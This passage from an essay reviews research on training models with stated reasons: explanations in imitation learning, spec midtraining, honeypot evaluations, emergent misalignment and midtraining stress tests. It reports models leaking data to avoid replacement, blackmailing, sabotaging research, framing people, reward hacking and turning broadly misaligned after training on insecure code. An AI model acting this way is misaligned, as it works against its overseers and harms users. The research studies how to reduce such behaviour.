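- a blue striped circle, unique in texture
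- a blue dotted square, unique in shape
- a blue dotted circle, unique in nothing

Learners trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, while those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The expert's actions did not indicate which of the two features to use. To predict a sentence about shape, a network has to identify the object with the unusual shape, and the part that picks actions probably then uses that information.

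As with machine-written thoughts, the explanations don't change what an ideal clone does in the recorded scenes, where all three rules choose the same object. They affect its choices only in new scenes, where the rules disagree.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla four worked text examples of the wand game. Only two of the three features ever mattered in the examples. The model could extend the strategy to the third feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

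They acknowledge that their causal diagrams were small and had no loops, that few experiments were possible, and that each learner's inputs and outputs fitted its task exactly. They expect learners that also train by acting to generally do better, and say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Three years later, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) resolved a similar ambiguity in language models, using documents instead of a sentence for each action. A Model Spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. The method first trains a model on a large, varied collection of machine-written texts that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, then on demonstrations, which here are chat transcripts. The first stage is called midtraining because it comes between general training on text and training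 on demonstrations.

In their simplest experiment, the transcripts contained preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordability, value American products, or just like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

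The first copy preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences showed the intended values less strongly, so the demonstrations also had an effect.

Li and colleagues chose two purposes and used the same recordings for both, so there was no true reason behind these preferences for a learner to discover. A choice between a cheap French cheese and an expensive American one would have separated the two values, but more cheese transcripts of the same kind would not have.

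They also tested the method on a safety problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may soon be replaced, and it can take a harmful action, such as leaking data, to prevent this. The demonstrations were single chat questions and answers, with no tools or long tasks. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The table shows how often two open models took the harmful action.

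| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither stage came close to these results alone. Documents followed by demonstrations without any written reasoning also did better than demonstrations with it.

The advantage depends on the number of demonstrations, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, training on demonstrations with written reasoning took about ten times as much data to match the combined method. With enough demonstrations, harmful actions almost disappeared under both methods, and the test became too easy to show any remaining difference. These comparisons used one training run each, and the combined method needed fewer demonstrations but also used 41 million tokens of documents.

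### Refusals with and without reasons

In the same month, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described related work on Anthropic's own models. The tests were "honeypots", invented situations that give a model a tempting opportunity to act unethically. Claude Sonnet 4 did so an average of 22% of the time across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

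The researchers first generated thousands of situations much like the test, had a model respond, and kept only the responses in which it behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right decision.

For a second set, they added instructions when generating the responses, such as telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The model again behaved well in every transcript they kept, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on the best set of this kind reduced the rate to about 3%.

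*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, describes the second set as rewritten responses. The longer account describes them as new responses to the same kind of situation, so the two sets may differ in more than whether they include reasons. The number of transcripts does not explain the results, which were similar when every set had exactly 8,000.

In another set of demonstrations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts that had brought the rate down to about 1%. They also improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests.

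The last step in producing the advice was the most important. A model reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the answer to fit. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The reasons in the final answers therefore came largely from a document explaining what the demonstrations are for.

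The team also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, which lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and they don't fully understand why some of them work.

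### Bad code for a good purpose

A stated purpose can also prevent a learner from drawing the wrong conclusion. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on conversations in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

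*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control experiment from the original study. The assistant's replies contained the same insecure code, but the users now asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these conversations did not show the broad misbehaviour. Examples in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) show how small the change was. One user asks for a profile form, while another asks for one with detectable flaws to check that a security scanner works.

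The original study's hypothesis was that the user's request explains the insecure code without any need to assume bad intentions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one assistant in a hundred is malicious and writes insecure code 90% of the time. A helpful assistant writes it 1% of the time when asked for ordinary code, and 90% of the time when asked for flaws. One unexplained piece of insecure code then raises the probability of malice from 1% to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the user asked for the flaws, the probability stays at 1% however many examples there are. Similarly, when the car won't start, finding the battery flat makes an empty tank less likely.

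The protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, then asked unrelated questions inside a message that resembled the training requests, mentioning a class to prepare for and legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when they asked the questions normally. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the reworded questions only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code gave almost no such answers with either wording. GPT-4.1 had apparently linked some of the bad behaviour to the teaching context, so the usual tests would miss it.

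### Are explanations just more training data?

Explanations make the training text longer, and extra text might help a learner regardless of its content. There is good evidence that the added length accounts for some of the benefit.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea behind *Teaching Claude Why* on a trivial habit. They trained a small model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But a sentence that only said the question was one of a larger set of problems raised the figure to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences helped less, and only the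 real reason made the habit almost universal.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a model to rate conversations and found that adding explanations to the ratings made it more accurate. They then replaced each explanation with words drawn at random from the whole set of explanations. For ratings of how natural a conversation sounded, this nonsense gave about a third of the improvement that the real explanations gave, averaged over six collections of conversations. Random words from a dictionary helped much less. Shah and colleagues suggest that the nonsense acts as noise that stops the model from fitting the training ratings too closely.

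A gain over bare demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a learner has used the reasons. Changing what an explanation says while keeping its length about the same is more informative. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a short instruction to every insecure-code example. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

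Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed rules to match the second's length. All three used the same amount of training text. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

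The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which the demonstrations stay the same and only the stated reason changes. In these experiments, one model favours cheap things and the other American ones, and one network relies on shape and another on texture. Extra text in general might make a learner better at its task, but it can't explain these differences.

In a broader sense, though, the explanations are training data. They contain information that different demonstrations could also have supplied, such as ones using scenes in which the unique shape and the unique colour belong to different objects. That would explain why Li and colleagues' demonstrations could catch up once there were enough of them. A sentence often provides the same information with less effort.

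### When demonstrations contradict the stated reason

A learner may also receive demonstrations that don't fit the reason it was given. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented job of assigning crews to trading voyages. One motive is to choose the cheapest crew, and the other is to follow a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions cost. They trained models on documents describing one of these motives, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice.

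When the motives later conflicted, the models usually acted on the one they had read about. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, although the models had trained on 190 million tokens of documents.

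Baines and colleagues call this brittle, and for a developer it is, because 2% of a large dataset could easily be mistakes. But the result is less strange if we count only the 164 demonstrations that distinguish between the motives, all of which were evidence against the motive stated in the documents. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well, so they are no evidence for either. A learner that treats a stated reason as a starting assumption, and demonstrations as evidence, should revise that assumption here.

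The model's statements about itself did not change to match. In ordinary conversation, the charter-trained model with the 164 contrary examples still endorsed the charter about as often as the one without them, so a developer who only asked it about its motives would not have noticed the difference.

The documents also had less effect on behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In another experiment, the demonstrations clearly favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven rules. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model that had read the same amount of unrelated text. For a smaller model the figures were 37% and 26%. The amount of text therefore doesn't explain the gain, but even the largest model had not learned the two rules reliably. The gain was smaller still when the documents only described those rules, without examples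 of anyone following them.

Other results are mixed too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that documents about well-behaved AI made no difference on tests in which a model acts as an agent, and that further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found a lasting benefit, but they used documents about the particular values they wanted and a different kind of reinforcement learning, so the two results don't directly conflict. In a test they ran only once, De la Fuente and Conmy measured how well one of Li and colleagues' trained behaviours survived later training on unrelated examples. At the worst point, a model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of the improvement, while one also trained on documents had lost 39%.

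The effect of a stated reason may also depend on how closely it is attached to the behaviour it explains. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when they later learned to do it. Stating during that later training that the behaviour was acceptable prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer a model when they create new associations, but have unpredictable effects when they have to override existing ones. Cheese and an invented charter are easier cases because a model has few earlier associations to unlearn.

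### Who knew the purpose

In every experiment where a stated reason settled what the learner should do, the reason came from someone who already knew the purpose, and none of the learners recovered a purpose from the demonstrations alone. The odd-one-out game's designers knew which feature they wanted the learner to follow. Li and colleagues chose the two values behind the cheese preferences, Anthropic wrote the constitution, and the users in the insecure-code conversations said what the code was for. Language models wrote much of the text, but people gave them the purpose.

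This fits the weaker reading of Ortega's claim but not the stronger one, because other people gave the learner the explanations and it did not have to invent them. A company with thousands of hours of factory video would have difficulty adding such explanations, because the person labelling the video may not know the purpose of a packer's actions, and the packer who does know is no longer there to ask.

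A true explanation would help with only part of the problem facing the car on the icy road. If a document gave the drivers' reason for slowing and the risk of skidding at speed, which the recordings don't show, the car could decide to slow down every time. To drive fast safely on dry days, it would still need to check for ice, either from a forecast or by testing its brakes.
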